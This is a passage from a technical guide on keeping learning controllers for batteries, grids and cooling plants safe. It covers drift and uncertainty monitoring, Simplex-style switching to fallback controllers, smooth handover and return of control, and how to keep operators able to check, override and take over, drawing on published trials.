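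Independent protection is the last barrier. Under the EU code, the owner and the system operator must agree in advance on changes to a generator's protection schemes. Each trip that follows a permitted command is a reason to investigate the filter as well as the controller.

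## Detecting unreliable behaviour and switching to a fallback controller

A safety filter checks one command at a time, so it can pass every command from a controller that has stopped working well. If an energy supplier moves its cheap hours from night to midday, a battery controller trained on the old prices may keep charging at night and selling at noon, with every setpoint inside the permitted range. A meter that slowly loses its calibration can cause the same problem, with worse consequences.

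The owner needs a monitoring program that runs alongside the filter and switches control to the fallback controller when the learning controller becomes unreliable.

### What to monitor

Bad inputs are the easiest fault to catch, because a few lines of code can find missing, frozen or impossible readings. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system whose forecasting model learns from new data every five minutes, so a bad reading can damage the model as well as the next command. The system checks for missing and impossible values, and it caps the size of each learning step to limit the harm from bad readings that get through. It keeps running by filling gaps with recent values for the same time of day. Because it could run this way for days, a monitor should count the substitute values.

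A sensor that is wrong by one degree passes all these checks, but comparing it with another sensor can reveal the error. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which reports live trials of a learning controller, gives an example. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be as cold as the water in the building's common supply pipe. The sensors at these two points did not always agree, and the readings jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller's sensors.

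Inputs can also be normal individually but unfamiliar in combination. A simple test measures how far current conditions are from the nearest example in the training data:

distance = √(sum of (difference in each input ÷ its usual spread)²)

If the nearest training example differs by 6 °C in temperature and 1.5 MW in load, and the usual spreads are 3 °C and 1 MW, the distance is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. Engineers can compare this with the typical distance between training examples. But the formula treats every unusual input as equally important, even one that barely affects the controller's decisions.

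The share of commands that the filter alters is another useful signal. If it normally alters 5% of a battery's five-minute commands, it will alter about two of the 36 it receives in three hours, so ten would be a strong sign that something has changed. But the change may be in the limits, since on a very hot day less transformer capacity is available for charging and the filter will cut back even a good controller's commands. The comparison should therefore be with days of similar load.

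### Prediction errors and slow drift

*An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of microgrid control, distinguishes *data drift*, a change in the inputs, from *concept drift*, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. A summer hotter than any in the training data is data drift. Households installing heat pumps can cause concept drift, which shows up in prediction errors because the same cold evening produces more load than before.

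Equipment also changes over time. In the cooling trials, chillers could lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and scale built up, then regain it immediately after cleaning. Several times during the trials, engineers also changed the software that carried out the learning controller's actions.

A running total can reveal a small but persistent error:

new total = max(0, old total + error − allowance)

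Suppose the battery's load forecast starts to run 0.5 MW low, and the monitor subtracts an allowance of 0.25 MW from each error before adding it to a running total. The total then grows by about 0.25 MW every five minutes and reaches an alarm level of 5 MW after about 100 minutes, even if no single error looks unusual.

Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but slows the response. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on radio interference, gives the standard result for a change whose statistics are known in advance. The average number of steps between false alarms is at least about eʰ, where h is the alarm level on a suitable scale, while the detection delay grows in proportion to h. At five-minute steps, raising h from 5 to 10 roughly doubles the delay but lengthens the guaranteed average time between false alarms from 12 hours to 11 weeks. Real forecast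 errors come in runs, which makes false alarms more frequent than the formula predicts, so engineers should test the alarm level on past records.

The monitor should also have a fixed reference period. If it redefines "normal" every month using the previous month's data, a slow enough drift will never set it off.

Drift is a reason to investigate, but *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that a detected change in the data does not mean that retraining will help. If the cause is a faulty meter, retraining fits the model to the faulty readings. *Distributed Edge-to-Cloud Architecture for Continual Harmonic Load Modeling* (2026) re-estimates its model of a site's electrical load when accuracy falls below 80%, and warns that a stricter threshold would trigger updates for brief, minor changes, while a looser one would delay updates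 for real ones.

### Ordinary randomness and the model's own ignorance

Suppose five separately trained models each predict the battery's earnings for the next day under the proposed plan. For Monday, all five predict €500, each with a standard deviation of €200. For Tuesday, they predict €100, €300, €500, €700 and €900, each with a standard deviation of €20.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
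| Randomness: average of the models' own variances | 40,000 | 400 |
| Ignorance: variance of the five central predictions | 0 | 80,000 |

When several models all forecast volatile prices, the uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the prices themselves. More training data wouldn't reduce it, and the fallback controller would face the same prices, so high aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to widen the margins. If each model forecasts a narrow range of prices but the ranges differ widely, the training data probably contained few similar days. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, and a high level of it is a reason to switch to the fallback.

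Disagreement between models can also make a controller more cautious without switching it off. In the cooling trials, several models predicted whether an action would break a limit, and the program added the standard deviation of their predictions to the prediction before checking it against the limit.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of reliability than disagreement is of unreliability. As with ERCOT's averaged forecasts, models trained on the same mild years can all be wrong at once. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that, for one common way of combining models, there was no explicit evidence that the uncertainty estimate shrinks as data accumulate. *RE-SAC* (2026), on controlling bus fleets, cautions that its results do not establish a true statistical separation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

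These signals call for different responses:

| What the monitor finds | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| An essential reading is missing, frozen or impossible | Switch immediately |
| The fallback will soon be unable to keep the equipment within its limits | Switch immediately |
| The models disagree strongly about the proposed command | Switch, after a few readings in a row if the process is slow |
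| The filter alters far more commands than on similar days | Switch, then investigate |
| The models agree that the outcome is highly variable | Keep the learning controller and widen the margins |
| Prediction errors are growing slowly | Widen the margins and investigate; switch if errors exceed them |

### A threshold based on states known to go badly

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, proposes a way to choose the number needed in the rule for strong disagreement and tests it on simulated networks. A learning controller sets the output of generators and batteries, switches capacitor banks and adjusts transformers in hourly steps over a day. The larger test network has 907 connection points, and each action consists of 286 numbers.

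Several neural networks, called *critics*, predict the total future reward if the controller's proposed action goes ahead. Each critic predicts a whole range of outcomes, and randomly disabling some of its units produces several slightly different predictions. In the smaller test, five critics with four predictions each give 20. The uncertainty score is the average squared distance between these predictions and their average:

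score = average over all predictions of ∫ (Q(τ) − Q̄(τ))² dτ

Q(τ) is the level that the reward will stay below with probability τ, according to one prediction, and Q̄(τ) is the average of Q(τ) over all the predictions. In the battery example, the five predicted ranges for Tuesday have the same shape, so the score is the variance of their centres, 80,000.

Zhang then sets the threshold in four steps:

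1. Simulate operating states that the controller did not train on.
2. Compare its long-run reward and limit violations from each state with those of a reference policy treated as optimal.
3. Keep only the states where the controller does much worse.
4. Set the threshold so that no more than a tolerated share of these bad states score below it.

With 200 bad states and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the threshold is near the tenth-lowest score. Nine of the 200 states score below it, so the rule would miss 4.5% of them. If the 200 states were independent, the miss rate on new states of the same kind could be anywhere from about 2 to 8%. The range is probably wider, because hours from the same simulated day are not independent.

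The states used to set the threshold came from simulated load surges, solar dropouts, price spikes and similar events, so the tolerated miss rate doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody simulated. The threshold also applies to only one trained model. Training deliberately pushes the critics apart so they don't become identical, and the scale of the score varies between training runs, so the owner has to recalculate the threshold after every retraining.

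When the score reaches the threshold, an optimisation program takes over. It uses a simplified form of the power flow equations to find the cheapest action that stays within the network and device limits for the current hour.

### What the simulations show

The score was barely better than much simpler methods at telling unfamiliar conditions from familiar ones. Zhang measured this as the chance that a random unfamiliar episode scores higher than a random familiar one. The result was 0.971 to 0.986 for the new score, depending on the number of critics, and 0.967 to 0.977 for four conventional methods, including a nearest-neighbour distance like the one above. The seven-critic version did worse than the five-critic version and three of the four conventional methods, so small differences here probably mean little.

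The new score was much better than conventional methods at identifying which unfamiliar conditions would hurt performance. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, compared with −0.22 to −0.16 for the conventional methods, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. A correlation of 0.61 still leaves many episodes out of order. The score's correlation with extra limit violations was weaker, at 0.46, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 for the others. The new score's advantage makes sense because the critics predict reward, so they disagree most where an unusual input affects the outcome, whereas a plain distance measure gives the same weight to harmless differences.

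In the final test, the score determined when to switch to the fallback controller. With a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the fallback ran in 75.8% of the held-out episodes. In the bad states, it removed 94.0% of the excess violation cost and recovered 90.7% of the lost reward. With a tolerated miss rate of 20%, it ran in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess cost.

The switch removed 94% of the excess, but it handed 75.8% of episodes to the fallback. Handing over the same share at random would have removed about 76% of the excess if the fallback had closed the gap completely in each episode. The score therefore accounts for the rise from 76% to 94%, or from 61.5% to 88% at the looser setting, which is still a real improvement. But Zhang did not use the conventional scores to control the switch, so the test doesn't show how much better the new score is for this purpose.

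A learning controller that switches to its fallback in most episodes also may not be worth using. The held-out episodes included many abnormal conditions, so the switching rate should be lower on ordinary days, but the paper doesn't report that rate separately. The learning controller is supposed to be faster, but speed matters little when decisions are an hour apart. An owner who sees similar results in a trial should ask whether the optimisation program could run all the time instead.

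### False alarms

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real problems. In Zhang's tests, the best version of the score flagged 5.8% of familiar episodes when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. If one day in a hundred is unfamiliar, there would be about 21 false alarms a year and three or four true ones.

Those false alarms may do harm if the fallback performs worse than the learning controller, and a simpler controller isn't always safer. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a simulation benchmark, compared learning controllers with a written voltage rule under heavier load than usual. The better learning controllers broke the voltage limits in 0.23 steps per run, the written rule in 0.33, and doing nothing in 0.93. All of these are small, and in normal conditions every method had violations at or near zero. But a monitor that switched from one of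 the better learning controllers to the written rule whenever the load was high would have slightly increased violations. Engineers should test the fallback in the same simulated storms and outages as the learning controller before they decide how readily to switch.

### Switching while the fallback can still cope

A switch is useful only if the fallback can keep the equipment within its limits from the state it inherits. Suppose the 10 MW battery must hold 14.5 MWh at six o'clock for its promised hour, and its owner lets the controller use some of that energy earlier in the day. If the transformer has room for 4 MW of charging, the fallback can add 3.8 MWh an hour at 95% efficiency. The least energy the battery can safely hold at handover is then

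14.5 − 3.8 × hours until six o'clock

This gives a minimum of 6.9 MWh at four o'clock and 10.7 MWh at five. If the learning controller leaves only 8 MWh at five, no fallback can meet the commitment. If rising local load limits charging to 2 MW, the minimum at five o'clock rises to 12.6 MWh. The monitor has to switch to the fallback before stored energy drops below the minimum, even if no model indicates a problem. Zhang's fallback would need a minimum like this too, because it optimises one hour at a time and may sell energy that the battery needs later.

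*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a formal rule. In a *Simplex* design, a decision program switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler one that engineers have proved safe. A state is *recoverable* if the simpler controller could take over and keep the system safe from then on. The decision program switches to the simpler controller if the high-performance controller's proposed command could break a limit during the next step or leave the system in an unrecoverable state at the end of it.

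Damare and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated solar inverter whose voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. The neural network brought the voltage to its target about a third faster than the fallback, a written droop rule. To test the switch, they replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the switch came after 127.4 steps, and the voltage would have broken its limit after 130.2. The rule therefore gives up very little performance, but each step lasts 3.2 milliseconds, so it gives only about nine milliseconds of warning. In the same experiment, a round trip to the computer running the neural network took 4.34 milliseconds. If the monitor ran on that computer too, the round trip would use up about half the warning.

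The safety proof also assumes an accurate model and measurements, and Damare and colleagues leave noise and other uncertainty to future work. An owner who copies the rule should therefore switch to the fallback controller earlier than the proof requires.

Some good fallback controllers, such as optimisation programs, are hard to prove safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that proof. In their case studies of robots and aircraft, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks still prevented collisions.

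### Avoiding a jump in output

Suppose the battery is discharging at 6 MW when the fallback takes over and calls for 2 MW of charging. Sending that command immediately would cause an 8 MW step, whereas the usual ramp limit of 2 MW a minute spreads the change over four minutes. The ramp has to start from the last command that was carried out, whichever controller issued it. Ali and colleagues define the limit on their chilled-water valves this way. If the switch happens because a limit is already broken, the priorities from the filter should apply, so that the ramp doesn't delay an urgent correction.

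The fallback controller can also cause a jump when it takes over. Many simple controllers keep a running sum of past errors and correct more strongly as it grows. If one runs in the background while another controller has control, its corrections have no effect, so the sum keeps growing and its first command after the switch may be enormous. One remedy is to keep adjusting the sum so that the background controller's output matches the actual command. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) uses a method of this type and reports smooth transitions in simulation. In *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019), each controller instead calculates only the change from a shared last output, and switching was smooth even during a disturbance.

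*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) uses a weighted average of the two controllers' outputs instead of switching abruptly between them. This can work for a continuous setting such as a battery's power, but not for an on/off command such as opening a breaker. Blending also leaves a suspect controller partly in control, so it is a poor choice when the switch follows a sensor fault or an impossible output.

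### Lost communication and corrupted measurements

Other parts of the system may fail more often than the algorithm. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) cites tests in a commercial building where failures frequently came from communication errors between programs. The fallback and its monitor should therefore run on site. A learning controller in a remote data centre could send a numbered message every minute, and the on-site computer could take over after three missed messages, before the battery's five-minute command expires. Google DeepMind (2018) describes similar precautions for data centre cooling, including constant communication between the cloud and the site, automatic failover to a neutral state if the system breaks a safety limit, and smooth transfers of control.

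The fallback may lose data too. If the transformer's load meter stops reporting, the fallback has to assume the year's highest load, 18 MW, which leaves no room for charging until the meter works again. When the link to the learning controller is restored, the on-site computer should keep rejecting that controller's commands until the conditions for return are met. Otherwise two controllers may send the inverter conflicting setpoints. If fifty batteries lose the same cloud service, they will all switch to their fallbacks at once, so the fleet's combined ramp limit has to apply to the fallbacks too.

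False readings, whether from a fault or an attacker, can mislead the monitor as well as the controller. In Zhang's simulations, the uncertainty score generally rose with the amount of tampering, but less consistently when the simulated attacker had no access to the model. For each network layout, Damare and colleagues searched 100,000 starting states for small disturbances that would make the neural network break a limit. They found between five and eight, and switching to the fallback prevented a violation every time. But the simulation started in those disturbed states, so the decision program and the fallback had accurate readings. If both had received the same false voltage reading as the neural network, switching might not have helped.

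At least one measurement should reach the monitor from a separate sensor over a separate connection. When two meters disagree and nobody knows which is right, the fallback can use whichever reading is safer for each limit. If one meter shows 14 MW of local load and the other 18 MW, the fallback should assume 18 MW when charging and 14 MW when calculating how much the site will export.

### Returning control

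If the monitor uses the same threshold for switching to the fallback controller and for returning, noise will make the system flip back and forth whenever the score is close to it. A lower threshold for returning prevents most of this. For example, the monitor might switch at a score of 50 and allow a return only below 30. If the score can change by at most 2 a minute, this gap guarantees at least ten minutes between switches. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a general version of this result. The guarantee requires the score to change gradually, and a faulty meter can make it jump, so the owner should also set a minimum time between switches directly.

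Rapid switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. Suppose that under either controller, a disturbance may first grow by a factor of up to κ but then shrinks by a factor of ρ at every step. After τ steps, it is at most κρ^τ times its original size. To ensure that it has shrunk before the next switch, each controller must stay in charge for

τ > log κ ÷ log(1/ρ)

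*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) uses this condition to keep the system's state bounded. With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.8, the minimum waiting time is five steps. However, a minimum time can delay a transition that the system needs (*Gain-Scheduling Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems with Linearized Operating Regions*, 2025). For a safety fallback, the waiting time should therefore apply only to returning control to the learning controller, and never block an urgent switch away from it. The fallback can still meet the stability condition by staying in control for longer after each urgent switch.

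Damare and colleagues allow a return to the learned controller only when the safety margin is at least m times its current change per step. In their simplest test network, raising m from 2 to 4 lengthened the average stay in the fallback from 7 to 16 steps. Sixteen steps take a twentieth of a second, which is long enough for the voltage to recover but too short for anyone to repair a meter.

Ali and colleagues use a much slower rule for their hotel equipment. The learning controller can take over after at least five hours in shadow mode if its predicted violation rate is below 0.40, and it automatically loses control if the measured rate reaches 0.60. The gap between these thresholds helps prevent repeated switching. However, five hours doesn't cover a full day, and such high violation rates would be unacceptable for a transformer. The controller has so far run only in shadow mode, on 104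 units, so the rule is untested in live operation.

For the 10 MW battery, reasonable conditions for an automatic return might be:

- All inputs have passed their checks for an hour.
- The uncertainty score has stayed below the lower threshold for the same hour, with the learning controller running in shadow mode.
- The battery holds enough energy for the fallback to take over again.
- The monitor has not already returned control twice that day.

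The hour and the limit of two are illustrative. After a third switch in one day, the battery should stay on the fallback until someone finds the cause. When the monitor measures performance after a return, it should also allow for the previous controller's lingering effects. The analysis of the cooling trials left out the two hours after each handover for this reason, but checks on operating limits must continue during that time.

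Damare and colleagues also retrained their neural network while the fallback was in charge, then returned control to it within a fraction of a second. This improved its performance slightly in simulation. On a real grid, it would put an untested model in control just after a failure, so the retrained network should first return to shadow mode, as usual after retraining.

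## Keeping operators able to approve, override and take over

Operators need information, time and practice to approve proposals, override commands and take over after a failure, and an owner can install the controls without providing any of these. For example, when the 10 MW battery keeps switching to its fallback controller, the person who has to find the cause may have watched the system run smoothly for months without ever setting the battery's output by hand.

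### What the operator needs to see

*Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) divides an operator's decision into four steps: perceiving the situation, working out what it means, exploring possible actions and their effects, and carrying one out. A screen that shows only "reduce charging to 1 MW" and an approve button supports only the last step, so the operator has to work through the first three alone or trust the program.

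In the earlier example where the local load jumps to 17 MW while the battery is charging, a more useful screen would show:

- **Proposed action:** reduce charging from 4 to 1 MW.
- **Expected effect:** the flow through the transformer falls from 21 to 18 MW, and the battery stores about 2.9 MWh less for every hour at the lower rate.
- **Limit at stake:** the transformer's 20 MW rating, less 2 MW of margins.
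- **Alternatives:** keep charging and overload the transformer by 5%, or stop charging and bring the flow down to 17 MW.
- **Time left:** how long the transformer can tolerate the overload, and what the program will do if nobody answers.

The screen should also show the age of the load reading, because a frozen meter would make every other line wrong.

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version of a tool in the control room of TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and part of the German one. This version proposed ways to reconnect lines at nine substations to relieve overloads the next day. For each proposal, operators could see the highest line loading at every time step, both with all equipment in service and after any single failure. They could also see how many substations would change and which equipment they couldn't switch remotely. The tool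 showed the default plan, which left the substations in their usual arrangement, alongside its proposals. Operators made the final choice, since they might have information the program lacked.

This version of the tool had no trained model, although TenneT calls it AI-based. It found its proposals by calculating power flows for a very large number of arrangements and searching for the best sequences. Operators' experience with it is therefore evidence about presenting options, but much weaker evidence about advice from a trained model.

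### The time budget

A system that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 96 in an eight-hour shift. If an operator takes three minutes to check each one, checking takes 4.8 hours and leaves 3.2 hours for all other work, in two-minute gaps.

That assumes the recommendations arrive evenly. If they arrive at random at the same average rate, some will come while the operator is still checking an earlier one. The average wait is then 2.25 minutes by a standard queueing formula, so the operator finishes checking a recommendation 5.25 minutes after it appears, on average. A command with a five-minute expiry would have lapsed by then. In a storm, the system might make 24 recommendations an hour, but the operator can check only 20, so the backlog would grow by four every hour.

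Three minutes may also be optimistic. In a simulator test at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), it took roughly ten minutes to find a problem on the grid, choose a remedy and carry it out. At that pace, 96 recommendations would take 16 hours.

One solution is to approve the battery's permitted range once an hour, as suggested earlier. An operator would then make eight decisions in a shift and could spend a quarter of an hour on each. Another is to check plans in advance. GridOptions produced 20 to 30 alternative plans a day, which operators reviewed the evening before. At three minutes each, this would take at least an hour. NESO, the British operator, found tools of this kind partly developed and in use at 13 transmission operators. Most needed a support team to run the simulations and advise the control room, so people who aren't also answering alarms do the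 checking.

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) draws on two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators thought aloud. Forecasts became more certain as real time approached, but the time left to act on them shrank. The paper therefore proposes a program that gives operators different help depending on how much time they have. A day ahead, the operator compares plans for several weather forecasts without committing to any. After a sudden outage, the operator tells the program which region to work on and gives it less than five minutes to find a plan. The program is still a design, and nobody has reported how well operators perform with it.

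### What happens when people work with these systems

The evidence from energy control rooms is thin. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports the PNNL test, in which a neural network recommended remedies for possible overloads to a single participant, a research engineer with control-room experience.

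Larger studies come from process control. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who used a simulated formaldehyde plant. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) covers 47 people on the same simulator, half of whom had advice from a system that included reinforcement learning. The scenarios and group sizes match so closely that the two papers probably share many participants, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

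| Study | Task | Accuracy with the advice | Speed with the advice | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viebahn and colleagues, 2025 | 8 grid operators using GridOptions | 90 out of 100 for completing steps in the tool; no comparison without it | Not reported | Not tested |
| Wenskovitch and colleagues | 1 engineer resolving possible overloads | Not scored; similar number of actions | Slightly slower, within chance | Not reported; the engineer often ignored the advice |
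| Amazu and colleagues | 42 of the 87 people, half with AI advice, handling plant faults | Better in one of three scenarios | Faster in the two simpler scenarios | Not reported |
| *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* | 47 people handling plant faults | Closer to the written procedure, but outcomes no better | Faster | Not reported |

The last column is the most important for safety, and it is empty. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test included no case where the tool gave a less than ideal solution. Their score of 90 shows that operators could find their way around the program, but not that they could judge a plan well. Only three operators rated the workload, and the researchers had picked two of them for their excellent results. These three sometimes skipped the final step of viewing the exact switching actions because they already knew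 them. That is reasonable for an expert, but an unexpected switching action would show up at that step.

In the formaldehyde studies, AI advice helped people recover faster from the two simpler faults. But when an overheating reactor set off a flood of alarms, the only significant difference was that the group with advice acknowledged more alarms. In the 2024 analysis, people with advice also reported a lower workload but had lower *situation awareness*, meaning a poorer grasp of what was happening in the plant, which is a problem if they have to take over.

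### Over-reliance

Direct evidence on bad advice has to come from aviation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid was wrong, its users did far worse than the students who had only their instruments. *Automation* compares the same events with and without an aid. It also found that people with the aid missed events, but they did modestly better when it worked properly.

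Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that it raises the share of correct responses from 95 to 97% when it is right but lowers it from 95 to 60% when it is wrong. It then does more harm than good if it is wrong more than about 5% of the time, and the threshold is lower if the missed events are the serious ones. Students in a basic simulator are a poor guide to how often an experienced grid operator would be misled, though I see no reason to think experience makes anyone immune.

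*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) lists anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one sees, among the biases that affect operators. Operators are likely to anchor on a recommendation that appears together with the alarm. When there is enough time, the program could prompt operators for their own plan before showing its proposal, at least on some shifts.

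### What an override rate means

Owners can easily count overrides, but a low rate may mean either that the system's advice is good or that operators have stopped checking it.

Suppose 1% of the recommendations in one control room are bad, and the operators catch all of them. In another, 5% are bad and the operators catch one in five. If nobody rejects good advice, both control rooms have an override rate of 1%:

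override rate = share of advice that is bad × share of bad advice caught + share that is good × share of good advice rejected

At 96 recommendations a shift, operators in the second control room let through nearly four bad ones every shift.

The owner can tell the two control rooms apart by occasionally inserting a recommendation known to be bad and recording whether the operator rejects it. Out of twenty such cases, the first control room should catch all of them and the second about four. Even a perfect score is limited evidence, because the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% by the earlier formula for clean trials.

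The test cases need some care:

- They should contain errors that the safety filter would pass, such as charging at 4 MW because a load meter has been frozen since morning. The filter already catches a proposal of 7,000 MW, so a person who catches it adds nothing.
- If the operator approves a bad case, the software must block the command and say at once that it was a test.
- Some cases should be good advice that looks odd. Otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual.
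- They should be rare, because people who see a bad recommendation every hour will be more alert than they are in normal operation.

Staff should know in advance that tests will happen, and nobody should run one during a real emergency. The results should lead to changes in the system before they count against individuals, since operators who fear a bad score will play it safe by rejecting good advice.

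The time people take to approve is an easier warning sign to measure than their performance on twenty test cases. If a proper check takes three minutes and the typical approval takes eight seconds, people are usually approving without checking properly.

High override rates also need explaining. In the PNNL test, the neural network identified equipment by the numbers used in the grid model, while operators know substations by name. It also recommended actions that differed from normal operating practice. The first problem calls for a better display, while the second calls for changes to the model itself, so operators should be able to give a reason for an override with one click. Operators can also be wrong to override, so the owner should check afterwards what would probably have happened if they had accepted the advice.

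### Do explanations help?

Many researchers want these systems to be explainable. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, argue that explainability helps operators and AI work together and improves decisions. The review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues more specifically that operators need to understand the assumptions and calculations behind a recommendation as well as the result. This is persuasive when the inputs may be wrong, because an operator who can see that a recommendation assumes 14 MW of local load can check that figure against the meter.

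The 2024 formaldehyde study provides a little evidence in favour. People who found the AI's suggestions easier to understand also tended to have better situation awareness (correlation above 0.4). But only about 25 people had the AI, and in a group that small, chance produces a correlation of that size about 5% of the time. The study compared many pairs of variables, so a few such results would be expected by chance. Even if the link is real, people who understood the plant better may have found the suggestions easier to follow.

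In the PNNL study, by contrast, the engineer trusted the neural network less than the written procedures in five of six scenarios. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making a system more transparent may not be enough to build trust unless it also performs better. The study had only one participant, so this is weak evidence. TenneT's eight operators differed in how much transparency they wanted.

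Increasing trust is the wrong goal for explanations, because operators may accept more bad advice as well as more good advice. Suppose explanations raise the acceptance of good advice from 80 to 95%, but also raise the acceptance of bad advice from 30 to 60%. The grid might then be less safe even though operators would report more trust. A useful trial would give operators a mixture of good and bad advice, with and without explanations, and count how often they accepted each kind. None of the grid or process-control studies above did this. Explanations also take time to read. An extra minute for each of 96 recommendations increases the total checking time from 4.8 to 6.4 hours.

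GridOptions shows operators evidence for and against several plans instead of defending one. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) say that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The design is sensible because operators can check a calculated line loading but often can't check a model's account of its own reasoning. However, the claim about reliance is untested unless someone has shown operators a set of plans that includes a bad one.

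Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote as part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI assistance for electricity, rail and air traffic that includes TenneT and the French grid operator RTE. The project may eventually fill some of these gaps. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world Network operation*, the official summary of the project's work up to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload, but gives no results from trials with operators.

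### Too many alarms

A learning controller adds alarms to a control room that already has many. If fifty batteries each receive a command every five minutes and the safety filter alters 5% of them, alerting operators to every altered command would produce 720 alerts a day, or one every two minutes. Operators would soon ignore them. The screen should instead show a single alert when the share of altered commands rises well above normal, and group all alarms with the same cause.

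Amazu and colleagues tested a simple version of this by filtering out less important alarms. During the alarm flood, significantly fewer people in the group with filtering made the error of letting the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. Seven of the study's 31 comparisons between the two groups were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance. In that scenario, the evidence is therefore better for ordinary alarm management than for AI advice.

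The most valuable alarm may be one that alerts the operator before the controller gets into difficulty. One of the 2021 Grid2Op competitions required controllers to report their confidence in their actions. Viebahn and colleagues wrote in 2022 that even the best controllers still failed in more than 30% of the test scenarios, and that alarms based on their confidence were about equally successful. Newer controllers may do better, and the assistant in AI4REALNET (2026) includes an alarm function. An owner should test how many minutes of warning such an alarm gives as well as whether it sounds, because an operator who needs three minutes to respond can't use a correct alarm that leaves only thirty seconds.

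### Keeping the skill to take over

Marot and colleagues describe a long-known irony of automation. People who supervise automatic systems need more skill than before, because they are left with the hardest cases, yet they get less practice. Learning a different part of the grid can take an operator months of manual study. An assistant with persuasive recommendations could gradually erode that knowledge, and nobody would notice the loss until the assistant failed. Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and manual problem-solving.

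For the battery, this could mean having operators take over from the learning controller for a planned shift and set the output themselves, with the safety filter and protection still active. The frequency of these shifts matters because operators take turns. In a control room with ten operators, one manual shift a month gives each person a turn every ten months, while one a week gives each a turn about every ten weeks. The learning controller can run in shadow mode during these shifts so that the owner can compare its proposals with the operators' choices.

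Operators should practice for rare emergencies in a simulator. The easiest drill is one where the screen goes blank, because everyone knows the system has failed. Operators also need drills where the system keeps giving plausible but wrong advice, where the fallback controller fails too, and where this happens during a storm. In training for four utilities, PNNL had the trainer interrupt the simulation with questions that tested operators' situation awareness. For the battery, the trainer might ask how much energy is stored, what it is committed to deliver that evening, and which controller is in charge. An operator who can't answer isn't ready to take over, even if every reading so far is normal.

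Operators also need to learn when a tool is reliable. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of British air traffic controllers, found that they constantly refine their judgment of when to trust their tools as part of everyday work. Grid operators could learn this sooner if they had a list of the conditions in which the learning controller did badly in testing, such as record cold or a line outage, and practised those cases.

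Each drill should measure how long operators take to notice the problem, decide and act. If a bad command would push the equipment past a limit in four minutes and the operators take six, more training may save about a minute. The owner should still narrow the range of commands the learning system can issue, or make the switch away from it automatic, because the slowest operator in the worst conditions will take longer than anyone did in the drill.

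## What pilots and operating experience have shown

Most published accounts of learning controllers operating real equipment come from cooling systems, where a person usually has time to correct a mistake. Fewer come from power grids and power stations, and in some of those the controller had less control than the title suggests.

### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data centre operators, who checked each recommendation and carried it out. The operators said the system had taught them some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but that following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 the system was sending commands itself, under the operators' supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble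 and Gao, 2018) describes how this version worked. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints, and sent it to the site.

The developers built in eight safety mechanisms:

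1. The program estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
2. The cloud program checks the chosen action against the operators' list of limits, and the site's own control system checks it again.
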